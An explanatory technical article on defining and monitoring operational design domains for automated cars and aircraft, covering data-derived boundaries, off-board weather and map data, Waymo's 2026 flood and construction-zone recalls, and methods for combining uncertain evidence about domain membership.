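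Recorded data can also show where a written ODD is wrong. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses "novelty" for data that satisfies every written limit but would have been outside if the specification had included another parameter. Smoke is an example for a car whose ODD doesn't mention it. Data that falls outside the written limits can also reveal a mistake. The paper gives the example of a take-off system with an upper speed limit of Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that limit, so the designers either meant to exclude these aircraft or missed a requirement.

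Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, go further and derive the ODD itself from records of past operation. Each recorded state, such as a combination of altitude and speed, becomes an anchor point. Around anchor $i$ the method places a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$, which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. A new state $x$ gets the combined score

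$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr),$$

and counts as inside when $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold. Two anchors that each contribute 0.6 give $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$, so a state near several recorded ones scores higher than a state near only one. The functions are wider where records are dense. If the developers know of states that must be excluded, the method narrows the nearby functions until those states score low enough. Separate recordings set the threshold, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of future states like those recorded.

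The researchers tested the method on data for two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose ODDs were already known. More than 99% of the test states that the method classified as inside the ODD were inside it. But with the threshold set for at most 10% wrong exclusions, the method found only 59% of the states inside the known ODD for the system that avoids collisions by climbing or descending, and 46% for the one that turns. The recorded states did not cover large parts of the permitted range. For a car, the same effect would exclude conditions that the test fleet had not encountered.

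A boundary derived from data can exclude gaps in the records. In another test, the researchers left out records in which two aircraft are close in altitude and seconds from their nearest approach. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the remaining records, wrongly included 55% of test points from the omitted region. The new method included 4.2%, or 0.55% when the researchers gave it examples of what to exclude. Standard statistical methods scored slightly higher on simple two-dimensional shapes, so the new method's main advantage is that it gives the same result whatever the order of the data, which makes it easier to audit.

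Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD shows where the data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If a fleet has often driven on icy roads and avoided accidents by luck, the derived ODD will include icy roads. Developers therefore still need a hazard analysis to decide which conditions to exclude.

### A learned monitor needs a domain of its own

Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their comparison because such a detector would need its own training and safety argument, which "would itself require another ODD". *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) similarly proposes that the part of a system that estimates a model's uncertainty should have a wider ODD than the model, since it has to work where the model no longer does.

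Suppose a driving network is reliable in the set of conditions $D_1$. Its monitor has to be reliable in a larger set $D_2$, because it must raise the alarm when the vehicle leaves $D_1$. If the monitor is also a trained network, something has to detect when the vehicle leaves $D_2$, and a third network for that purpose would have a limit $D_3$:

$$D_1 \subset D_2 \subset D_3 \subset \cdots$$

Each step can make an undetected exit rarer, but adding more trained networks never completes the argument.

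A learned monitor can still be acceptable. Recognising that an image is too foggy to use is easier than finding a pedestrian in it, so $D_2$ can be much larger than $D_1$, and developers can test the monitor in conditions where they would never let the car drive. The monitor's safety case then has to state where the monitor stops working.

Defining the ODD without neural networks does not fully avoid the regress either. Comparing a rainfall rate with a limit of 10 mm per hour requires no training, but the rate may come from a neural network that reads camera images, and the weather classifiers described earlier became much less accurate on unfamiliar streets. The kernel method also needs parameter values that something else has measured. The regress ends only if at least one check uses a measurement whose failure conditions engineers know and can detect. A thermometer in the road surface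 comes closer to this than another neural network that reads camera images, but it covers only the place where it is installed.

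## Weather services, maps and other vehicles as a second source

Off-board information is data that reaches the vehicle from outside, such as readings from a thermometer in the road surface, weather alerts, live maps and reports from other vehicles. This data does not depend on the vehicle's cameras, so it remains intact when fog or mud blocks their view. It can also describe a road that the vehicle will not reach for another ten minutes.

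Off-board information can also distinguish conditions that look identical from the vehicle, such as shallow and deep water. A flood gauge measures the depth directly. A weather alert indicates only that deep water is more likely across a whole district, not which patches are deep.

The usual weakness of outside data is that it covers a larger area than the stretch of road the car is about to enter, or describes conditions at an earlier time.

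### Resolution, delay and coverage

The figures below are rough magnitudes, and networks differ a good deal between countries.

| Source | Resolution | Delay | Coverage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather radar | About 1 km | 2–10 minutes | Most of a country, with gaps behind mountains | Measures rain in the air, not water on the road |
| Official weather alert | A district or county | Hours ahead for large storms, sometimes after the event for sudden ones | National | Too broad or too late |
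| Roadside station | A few metres | 1–15 minutes | One point every few tens of kilometres | Conditions differ between stations |
| Live map | A lane or road section | Minutes to days | Mostly planned works and major roads | Missing or outdated entry |
| Reports from other vehicles | Metres to tens of metres | Under a second to minutes | Busy roads | No equipped vehicle has passed |
| Fleet operator | One street to a whole city | Minutes to an hour | Wherever the fleet drives | Too many vehicles need help at once |

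Weather radar sends out pulses and measures the echo from raindrops. The beam gets higher with distance because operators tilt it upward and the Earth curves away beneath it. At a tilt of half a degree, the centre of the beam is about 1.5 km above the ground at a distance of 100 km. Drops falling from that height at 6 m/s take about four minutes to reach the road, and a wind of 10 m/s carries them 2.5 km sideways in that time. Radar is therefore useful for warning a car of a storm, but it can't reliably show whether a particular street is getting more than 10 mm of rain per hour. It also doesn't measure the depth of floodwater, which depends on the drains, the slope and earlier rain as well as current rainfall.

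Official alerts add a forecaster's judgement, which takes time. In the United States, the National Weather Service draws a flash flood warning as a polygon, and many of the roads inside it never flood. An operator that suspended service in a city for every warning would often do so while most streets were passable.

Roadside stations are much more precise. Many measure the temperature and wetness of the road surface, and some measure visibility. But each reading applies to only one place. A station may record a surface at 1°C while a bridge 5 km away, which also loses heat from below, is freezing over. Road agencies often put stations at known trouble spots, so a good reading there is some evidence, though far from proof, that conditions on the road nearby are also good.

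With live maps, much of the delay is human. Europe's DATEX II and the American Work Zone Data Exchange are standard formats for publishing roadworks and closures, and a computer can pass on an entry within seconds. Someone still has to make the entry, and crews start early, finish late and move their cones. If the lane layout at a work site changes twice a day on average, at random times, the chance that it has changed since the last update is

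$$1 - e^{-2a},$$

where $a$ is the age of the map in days. A day-old map is out of date with a probability of 86%, and a five-minute-old one with a probability of 0.7%, provided that the crew reports each change at once.

Other vehicles can report hazards that no station covers. Volvo, for example, has cars that pass slippery-road warnings to one another through a central server. Direct radio between vehicles is faster, but it reaches only a few hundred metres. Friction reports are scarce, because gentle driving reveals so little about grip. If $q$ vehicles pass per hour, a share $p$ of them can send reports, and a share $r$ of those brake or steer hard enough to measure friction, the average wait between reports is

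$$\frac{1}{q\,p\,r}.$$

If 1,000 vehicles an hour use a road, 10% of them are equipped to report grip and 2% of those brake hard enough to measure it, one report arrives every half hour on average. At three in the morning, with 50 vehicles an hour, the average wait is ten hours. Coverage is thinnest on empty roads on winter nights, when ice is likely. A map without slippery-road reports may mean good grip or just that no equipped vehicle has braked hard there recently. Grip also depends on the tyres, so a report from a car on new winter tyres may overstate the grip available to one on worn summer tyres.

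A fleet operator can combine all these sources with observations from its own vehicles, and can respond by closing a street to its cars or taking the whole fleet off the road.

### The TM4CAD proposal

Public road authorities already own many of the stations, cameras and closure records. TM4CAD, a project for the Conference of European Directors of Roads in the early 2020s, worked out how they could supply this data to automated vehicles. Under its framework, called "distributed ODD attribute value awareness", an ADS needs the current value of every attribute in its ODD but does not have to measure each value itself. On-board sensors are the natural source for some attributes, such as the vehicle's speed, but a road authority or traffic centre may be better placed to supply others, such as visibility beyond the next bend or a planned lane closure.

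The authority supplies the value, and the vehicle compares it with the limits of its own ODD. For example, a traffic centre might report a visibility of 120 m on a stretch of motorway, which is within the ODD of a car that needs at least 100 m but outside the ODD of one that needs at least 150 m. The authority therefore does not need to know every manufacturer's limits, and one feed can serve vehicles with different ODDs.

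TM4CAD also examined how this fits with an existing scale for roads, Infrastructure Support for Automated Driving (ISAD). The scale has five levels, from E, for roads with no support, to A, for roads where the infrastructure can guide individual vehicles. A manufacturer can tell from a road's level roughly what equipment to expect. The level can't replace the individual values, because a domain monitor needs each of the authority's measurements along with its location, time and possible error.

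The main obstacles are probably cost, liability and limited coverage rather than technology. An authority would have to pay for sensors and maintenance on thousands of kilometres of road before many vehicles could use them, and it might be liable if a wrong value contributed to a crash. A manufacturer can't rely on data that stops at a national border or at the end of the motorway network. The proposal therefore looks most useful where one operator runs vehicles on a few known routes.

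### Waymo and the floods of 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has used weather alerts to decide when its fleet should drive. On Christmas Day 2025, it paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Three floods in 2026 tested this approach.

TTNews reports that the first was in San Antonio on 20 April. An empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". So the car's sensing worked, at least in part, but its response failed. Waymo says the defect affects higher-speed roads, where a vehicle may slow for such water but not stop.

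Waymo restricted its service the same day, and on 24 April its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was elevated. Waymo described this as modifying the "approved scope of operation", which amounts to narrowing the ODD. This also suggests that the flooded road in San Antonio had been inside the approved scope. If so, even a perfect domain monitor would have reported that the car was within its ODD.

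The narrower scope depends on flood risk, which a car cannot measure with its own sensors, so the remedy moved part of the detection task to outside data. On 11 May 2026, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* that it still had to describe a remedy in an amended report. As of early December 2026, Waymo does not appear to have published a final remedy.

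In Atlanta on 20 May, the official flood warning came too late. Waymo told the city's newspaper, AJC, that the streets flooded before the authorities had issued a flash flood advisory, and that NWS alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring. One car needed recovery and "a handful" of others got stuck for a while. AJC videographer Rachael Knudsen's commute in a Waymo, which normally takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours. Her car got stuck in a flooded church car park, where it had tried to pull over for safety, and then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge it took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through. Staff had to reverse it out remotely twice.

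Waymo then stopped service more widely, pausing it in five cities while it monitored weather and road conditions, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that the pause covered six cities by 25 May.

San Francisco flooded on 18 November 2026. This time Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents. Waymo paused the service at about 11 am, but cars were already stuck by then. At about 10:20, one stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes, Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. By that time, a rider elsewhere in the city had spent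 an hour and a half in a Waymo that pulled over about ten times, and he could no longer reach customer support. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) quotes the San Francisco Chronicle on another rider, whose car froze on Fell Street. Three specialists in turn needed half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane.

The car on Oak Street stopped for the water, which the one in San Antonio had failed to do. But it stopped in what a bystander described as the shallowest flooded lane, and other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get past. Stopping can be hazardous, so it is important that the warning arrives before the car reaches the flood.

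Five days later, Waymo acted much further ahead of the bad weather. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company announced on Sunday 22 November that it would stop all Bay Area rides from 4 am on Monday. Forecasters expected unusually high tides from Monday and a storm from Tuesday.

### Whether the warning arrives in time

All of these cases fit a simple timing model. Start the clock when the cause of the hazard begins, for example when heavy rain starts to fall. Let $T_a$ be the time until a usable warning reaches the vehicle or its operator, $T_r$ the time needed to get the vehicle out of danger after that, and $T_h$ the time until the road becomes impassable. The outside source prevents the vehicle from meeting the hazard only if

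$$T_a + T_r < T_h.$$

A forecast makes $T_a$ negative because the warning comes before the rain. Suppose instead that an alert arrives 15 minutes after the rain starts, and an underpass floods 25 minutes after the rain starts. An operator that lets every car finish its trip might need 20 minutes to clear the streets, so some cars could still be driving 10 minutes after the underpass floods. A car that can reroute around the underpass within a minute of the alert does so at least nine minutes before the flood.

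In Atlanta, if Waymo's account is right, $T_a$ for the official advisory was longer than $T_h$, so no response to it could have been fast enough. In San Francisco on 18 November, the warning came early but the full response came late, at least 40 minutes after cars had begun to stall. Reducing the fleet beforehand exposed fewer cars but did not protect those that stayed on the road. The pause of 23 November passes the test easily, but it removed the service from a whole region, including the many streets that would have stayed dry.

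Weather sources would not detect a flood from a burst water main, because there is no rain to trigger an alert. AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to such a flood, and the company did not answer.

In practice $T_h$ varies from storm to storm. If it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 minutes, the warning comes in time with probability

$$P(T_h > T_a + T_r) = e^{-(T_a + T_r)/60}.$$

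With the 35 minutes from the example, that is 56%. Halving the response time to 10 minutes raises it to 66%, and rerouting within one minute raises it to 77%. Getting the alert ten minutes sooner would help as much as responding ten minutes faster, but the operator controls only the response. Even with an instant response, the 15-minute alert would come too late in 22% of storms, so the vehicle still has to recognise and avoid water on its own.

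### Closed freeway lanes

Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 seem at first to involve outdated maps. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. In Phoenix, Waymo vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo vehicles in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

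The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

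In the filing for the first of these recalls, Waymo attributes the events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It does not blame its maps or state that the cars had left their ODD. The remedy makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which suggests that Waymo expects its system to handle some driving there. DRIVE PILOT's California permit, by contrast, excludes construction zones, so the same event would clearly be a domain exit for that system.

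Waymo describes the Phoenix construction zones as "pre-planned", so somebody knew about them before the cars arrived. Closures entered on the map in time would have kept the cars off the ramps even if their cameras missed the signs. Waymo evidently saw value in this too, because besides the new software it made operational changes to identify planned zones better.

A map would have helped much less in one of the November incidents that Rivers describes, in which a Waymo tried to overtake police cars forming a rolling roadblock and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Maps will rarely show a roadblock that is moving and only minutes old, or an officer directing traffic by hand. Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day over a case involving such an officer, in which a car followed the officer's directions, then lost sight of the officer and had a collision.

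### False reports and lost connections

Outside data can be wrong through error or malice. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 smartphones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. Direct vehicle-to-vehicle messages in Europe carry digital signatures, which confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Signatures would not have stopped Weckert, because his phones and their positions were genuine. A car with a faulty friction estimator can likewise send a validly signed warning that a dry road is slippery.

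False outside data can do more harm if it can lift restrictions as well as add them. A false flood report causes a detour or a needless stop, but a false "all clear" could send a car into water that its own sensors had flagged. It is therefore safer to let outside data add restrictions but not lift those based on the vehicle's own readings. An attacker could still stop a fleet by reporting invented hazards, so the vehicle's response should depend on the strength of the evidence. One unconfirmed report might justify slowing down, and a second from an unrelated source might justify changing route.

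A car that receives no flood alert may have no flood ahead, or it may have lost its connection. The server can help the car tell the two apart by sending a short message every minute, even when nothing has changed. After several missed messages, the car should treat every attribute that depends on the feed as unknown. Each value also needs an expiry time that suits the hazard, perhaps a few minutes for flooding and a day for a long-term closure. Connections are also likely to fail when the car needs them most, because storms cut power to phone masts, and underpasses, which flood first, often have poor reception.

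### Many vehicles on one feed

Cars that share a feed tend to fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 2% chance of missing a flood warning in a storm. If the misses are independent, about 20 cars miss the warning in each storm, and almost never more than 40. If all the cars rely on one feed that fails in 2% of storms, the average is still 20 per storm, but it comes from all 1,000 cars missing the warning in one storm out of 50.

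Cars in a fleet also share remote staff. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff for confirmation first, and Smart Cities Dive reports that these requests came in faster than Waymo could handle them. If 30 people each took two minutes per request, they could clear 900 an hour, which is ample on a normal day, but if 1,500 requests arrived at once, the last car would wait 100 minutes.

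Waymo responded with updates, announced in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that tell its vehicles about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". The updates should reduce the load on staff, but they also make the fleet more dependent on the outage data.

Shared data can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. Suppose a mistaken flood alert makes ten cars slow down on the same street. If the operator's software counts slow cars as evidence of flooding, ten cars now appear to confirm the alert, although none of them has detected any water. To prevent this, each report has to record where its information came from, so that the software counts the original alert only once.

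## Combining the evidence into an estimate of domain membership

A domain monitor may have a visibility estimate from the cameras, a road temperature from a station 5 km away and a position from the satellite receiver, each with its own error and age. It has to use these to estimate whether the true state $x$ lies in $D$, the set of states the ODD permits. It can calculate the probability that $x$ lies in $D$, or it can calculate a set of states that should contain $x$ and check whether that whole set lies inside $D$.

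### One reading near a limit

Suppose an ODD requires visibility of at least 150 m, and the cameras estimate 160 m with a standard error of 20 m. If the errors are normally distributed and every visibility was equally plausible before the reading, the probability that the limit holds is

$$P(V \ge 150 \mid y) = \Phi\left(\frac{160-150}{20}\right) = \Phi(0.5) \approx 0.69,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A monitor that only compares 160 with 150 would report "inside" and ignore a 31% chance that the car is outside.

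For the set-based check, the monitor can take 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. Here that range, $X$, runs from 121 to 199 m. The monitor then has three possible verdicts:

$$\text{inside if } X \subseteq D, \qquad \text{outside if } X \cap D = \varnothing, \qquad \text{otherwise unknown}.$$

Part of the range lies below 150 m, so the result is "unknown". With the same standard error, the estimate would have to reach about 189 m for "inside" or fall below 111 m for "outside".

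Near the limit, the probability is more informative than the set-based check. The check returns "unknown" for estimates of both 185 m and 115 m, but the probabilities of being inside the domain are 96% and 4%.

However, the probability also depends on the visibility assumed before the reading. If visibility on this road averages 300 m with a standard deviation of 100 m, the reading of 160 m gives a probability of 78%. On foggy mornings, if it averages 100 m with a standard deviation of 30 m, the same reading gives 31%. The set-based check needs a reliable bound on the error instead of such an assumption.

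### Adding readings over time

A monitor can update either kind of estimate with each new reading. For the probability, write $y_{1:t}$ for all measurements up to time $t$. The update is

$$p(x_t \mid y_{1:t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x_t)\int p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})\,p(x_{t-1} \mid y_{1:t-1})\,dx_{t-1}.$$

The integral carries the previous estimate forward and allows for changes in conditions since then. The first factor gives more weight to states that fit the new reading. Summing the result over all states in $D$ gives the probability of domain membership.

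This calculation treats the errors of successive readings as independent. In steady fog, 16 independent readings that average 160 m reduce the standard error to 5 m and raise the probability to 98%. But suppose 15 m of the original 20 m error comes from one cause that affects every reading, such as a wrong assumption about the lighting. Software that assumes independence would still report 98%, although no number of readings can raise the probability above $\Phi(10/15)$, or about 75%.

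The set-based update first widens the old set to include every state the world could have reached since the last reading. It then keeps only the states that are compatible with the new reading. Suppose the error never exceeds 40 m and visibility changes by at most 5 m between readings:

| Reading | Range from this reading alone | Old range, widened by 5 m | Range after combining | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
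| 160 m | 120–200 m | None | 120–200 m | Unknown |
| 185 m | 145–225 m | 115–205 m | 145–205 m | Unknown |
| 195 m | 155–235 m | 140–210 m | 155–210 m | Inside |

If the second reading had been 260 m, the two ranges would not have overlapped. At least one of the assumed bounds would then be wrong, possibly because a sensor is faulty.

### Twelve limits at once

An ODD has many limits, and the vehicle is inside only if all of them hold. If limit $i$ holds with probability $p_i$, then whatever the dependence between the limits,

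$$1 - \sum_i (1-p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all hold}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

If twelve limits each hold with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them hold is between 0.88 and 0.99, and is $0.99^{12} \approx 0.89$ if they are independent. To guarantee 0.99 for the whole ODD regardless of how the limits depend on each other, each limit would need a probability of about 0.9992. A visibility estimate with a standard error of 20 m would then have to be at least 213 m to satisfy a minimum of 150 m.

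The same difficulty arises with sets of possible values. If twelve ranges each have a 95% chance of containing their true value, the chance that all twelve do could be as low as 40%, and is 54% if their errors are independent. To guarantee at least a 95% chance for all twelve together, each range needs about a 99.6% chance, which widens the visibility range from 121–199 m to 103–217 m.

One or two poorly measured attributes usually account for most of the doubt. If visibility has a 0.69 probability of being within its limit and the eleven other attributes have a probability of 0.99 each, the probability that all twelve are within their limits is between 0.58 and 0.69. In this case, measuring fog more accurately would help far more than using a more accurate clock.

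*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) studies how to combine monitors that each check one assumption behind a safety proof. If the assumptions are independent and the monitors' probabilities are accurate, multiplying those probabilities gives the probability that all the assumptions hold. Independence was approximately true in the paper's case studies, and the paper describes it as a cautious assumption unless a single cause can violate several of the proof's assumptions.

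When limits share a cause of failure, multiplying their probabilities can underestimate the chance that they all hold. Sleet, for example, reduces both visibility and grip. If two limits each hold with probability 0.9 and always fail together, the joint probability is 0.9, but the product is only 0.81. The product is too high when limits fail in opposite conditions. For example, an ODD might exclude both low sun and darkness, and around sunset darkness begins soon after the low sun ends. A shared cause is most dangerous when it also corrupts the estimates. A wrong map position can make the vehicle look up both the wrong road type and the wrong speed limit, with high confidence in each.

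Limits that depend on each other also complicate the shape of $D$. Christensen and colleagues note that convex polytopes, shapes with flat sides and no dents, represent an ODD cleanly but cannot model nonlinear relationships. For example, a system might be allowed to drive at up to 70 km/h on dry roads and up to 40 km/h in rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour. The smallest convex shape that contains both permitted regions also contains 50 km/h in rain of 5 millimetres per hour, which the ODD forbids. Checking the dry and rainy cases separately avoids this error.

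### Overconfident inputs and missing data

A monitor is calibrated if a limit holds in 90% of the cases in which the monitor reports 90%, and likewise for every other value. Small calibration errors grow when a vehicle combines many attributes. If twelve monitors each report 0.99 but are right only 97% of the time, the product of their reports is 0.89, while the true joint probability is 0.69, assuming independence. Much larger errors occur in practice. For example, the plain friction filters that Ojala tested greatly understated their uncertainty.

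A well-calibrated monitor can still be useless. On a route where visibility is sufficient 99% of the time, a monitor that always reports 0.99 is perfectly calibrated but never detects fog. Developers therefore need to check calibration separately in fog, at night and near the limit, and check that the reported probability falls when conditions get worse.

A missing reading can itself be evidence. Suppose dense fog is present 5% of the time, and the visibility software produces no estimate in 40% of dense fog but only 2% of other conditions. When the estimate is missing, the probability of dense fog is

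$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.51.$$

A monitor that skipped the missing reading would leave the probability at 5%.

In the set-based method, the range of possible values widens automatically when no new readings arrive. If the last visibility range was 155–210 m and visibility can change by 5 m per second, the lower end reaches the 150 m limit after one second without a reading, and the verdict returns to "unknown". When an attribute is missing, the vehicle is still outside its ODD if another limit is clearly broken, but the verdict has to be "unknown" if every other limit holds.

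### Turning written limits into rules

*Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, argues that existing research lacks a general strategy for monitoring systems that rely heavily on machine learning. Researchers have built monitors that combine evidence in quite different ways.

The most direct way is to turn each written limit into a rule. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta and colleagues) describes a way to automate much of this for aircraft. An engineer enters the ODD in a graphical tool, which exports the bounds for each attribute. A script then translates these bounds into RTLola, a formal language for checking streams of data, and creates an alarm condition for each one. The engineer can also add warning bounds, such as 25 and 45 m when altitude is limited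 to 20 to 50 m.

The researchers defined limits on altitude, speed, pitch and roll. They ran the generated rules on logs from drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737, whose autopilot they commanded to break the limits. The rules flagged an altitude violation in a drone log. The researchers consider the approach validated in both cases, but they do not report rates of missed exits or false alarms.

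Most of the difficulty was in connecting the rules to the data. The ODD gives altitude in metres above the ground, while the drone's log gives it in millimetres above sea level, so someone has to match the names, units and offsets by hand. In the sample output, the limits of 20 and 50 m appear as 200 and 230, which is consistent with the ground being 180 m above sea level. If that offset were 10 m too low, the monitor would give no warning when the drone flew up to 10 m below its real lower limit.

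The method also assumes that sensors can measure every attribute, directly or through a defined combination of readings. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption may not hold for attributes such as cloudiness or an urban environment. They conclude that if an attribute has no suitable sensor, or its sensor fails, the system cannot determine whether it is inside the ODD and cannot safely use the learned component.

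### Flight tests of a monitor

A related monitor from the German Aerospace Center has flown on a six-rotor drone that stood in for an air taxi. A neural network searched the camera images for people on the landing pad. In the tests by Torens and colleagues, the ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s, camera angles within 10° of vertical and a fenced-off flight area. The monitor took position, speed and orientation from a flight controller and used a terrain map to calculate height above the ground. A second monitor checked for unfamiliar images. The software treated the network's detections as trustworthy only if both monitors found no violation.

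In October 2022 the researchers made twelve flights, eleven of them over mannequins. Six flights deliberately broke a limit on height, speed or camera angle. From the 6,993 recorded images, the researchers labelled a random sample of 587:

| Labelled images | Share of detections that were correct | Share of mannequins found |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 74% | 51% |
| Inside the ODD only | 96% | 87% |

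This is good evidence that the network works better within the limits. The size of the improvement depends partly on how many flights the researchers chose to make outside the ODD. Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, so being inside it would not by itself make a landing safe.

The test is weaker evidence for monitoring a road vehicle's ODD, because a drone can measure height, speed and camera angle fairly directly. The aircraft's wider operating conditions also required daylight and good weather, but the ODD monitor had no weather input. On the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. A measure of the edges in each image clearly separated the blurred images from the others, while brightness, saturation and entropy did not.

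### Learning the boundary from simulated failures

When nobody knows which conditions make a system fail, developers can search for them in simulation. Torfah, Junges and colleagues did this in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021) for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses a wing camera to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. They treated the network as a black box and ran 500 simulations with different weather, times of day and starting positions. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there.

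The method keeps only inputs that the aircraft could observe reliably in operation. It leaves out the camera images because the monitor checks the network that uses them. Software then cuts each simulation into short windows and labels a window safe if, after a gap of five time steps, the aircraft meets the requirement in at least eight of the next ten steps. These labels train the monitor to predict failures early enough for another controller to take over.

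The learning algorithm builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and weights missed failures more heavily than false alarms. When identical inputs lead to different outcomes, a cautious developer can label all windows with those inputs unsafe, but this causes more false alarms.

The first monitor used only the weather, the time and the starting position. It raised most of its alarms in clear weather between noon and 6 pm, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. The aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, near a stretch where black skid marks covered the centreline. A second monitor also received information about skid marks. It switched to a simulated manual controller after the aircraft had been over the marks for ten time steps, and switched back once the aircraft had passed them.

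A decision tree can learn that the afternoon is a problem only when the sky is clear, which separate limits on time and cloud cover would not express. However, the simulator supplied the skid-mark data, and a real aircraft would need a sensor to detect the marks. Even a coarse division of the inputs gives 6,144 combinations, so 500 simulations may well miss some important ones. The paper shows example runs of the monitors but does not give their error rates.

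### Rules that people can read

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, instead learned rules from real driving images. Their inputs were the weather, the type of scene, the time of day and measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast. The method groups similar conditions around typical examples called prototypes. Conditions $o$ belong to the group with prototype $p_k$ to the degree

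$$\mu_k(o) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert o - p_k\rVert^2/\sigma_k^2},$$

which is 1 at the prototype and one half at a distance of $\sigma_k$. Because membership is a matter of degree, the rules are called fuzzy. Each rule predicts whether an object detector will be reliable in conditions near its prototype.

Training on 6,127 images produced ten groups, two of them unreliable. One was a city street on a clear night with low brightness and contrast. The researchers wrote an ODD that excluded both unreliable groups, then tested the monitor on the 87% of 2,626 further images that lay inside it. They compared it with other classifiers and with random guessing:

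| Monitor | Detector error, alarm raised | Detector error, no alarm | No error, alarm raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.2% of images | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The fuzzy monitor raised few false alarms mainly because it raised few alarms of any kind. It caught about 4% of the detector's errors, while random guessing caught about half. The first two columns should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from about 40% to 47%, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

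Salvi and colleagues attribute the small safety gain to the ODD, which had already excluded the worst conditions. This explanation is hard to accept for errors in general, because the detector still made errors in about 41% of the images inside the ODD. It is more plausible for missed objects that could lead to a collision with a stopped car. These misses occurred in only about 0.5% of images, and the fuzzy monitor caught none of them.

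The rules are still useful for explaining where a detector fails. The method is incomplete as a domain monitor because the researchers assume that a separate monitor detects ODD exits. The weather and scene labels also came with the dataset, but a car would have to estimate them while driving.

### A network of causes

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* describes a method that combines evidence by converting a fault tree, which maps the causes of a hazard, into a Bayesian network, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. While the car drives, the software enters the observed weather, road type and speed into the network, which calculates how much confidence to place in the object detector. The calculation also accounts for the completeness of the training data, the detector's own uncertainty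 and the adequacy of its testing.

A Bayesian network can represent sleet as a common cause of poor visibility and low grip, so it need not treat the two as independent. If a rain reading is missing, the network can average over the possible amounts of rain. But the results depend on the probability tables, which experts usually fill in at first. Developers can later revise them with simulated or operational data.

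The researchers demonstrated the method in a simulation where the weather changed as a valet-parking car drove. They report no accuracy or calibration figures, so there is no evidence yet that the method is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%.

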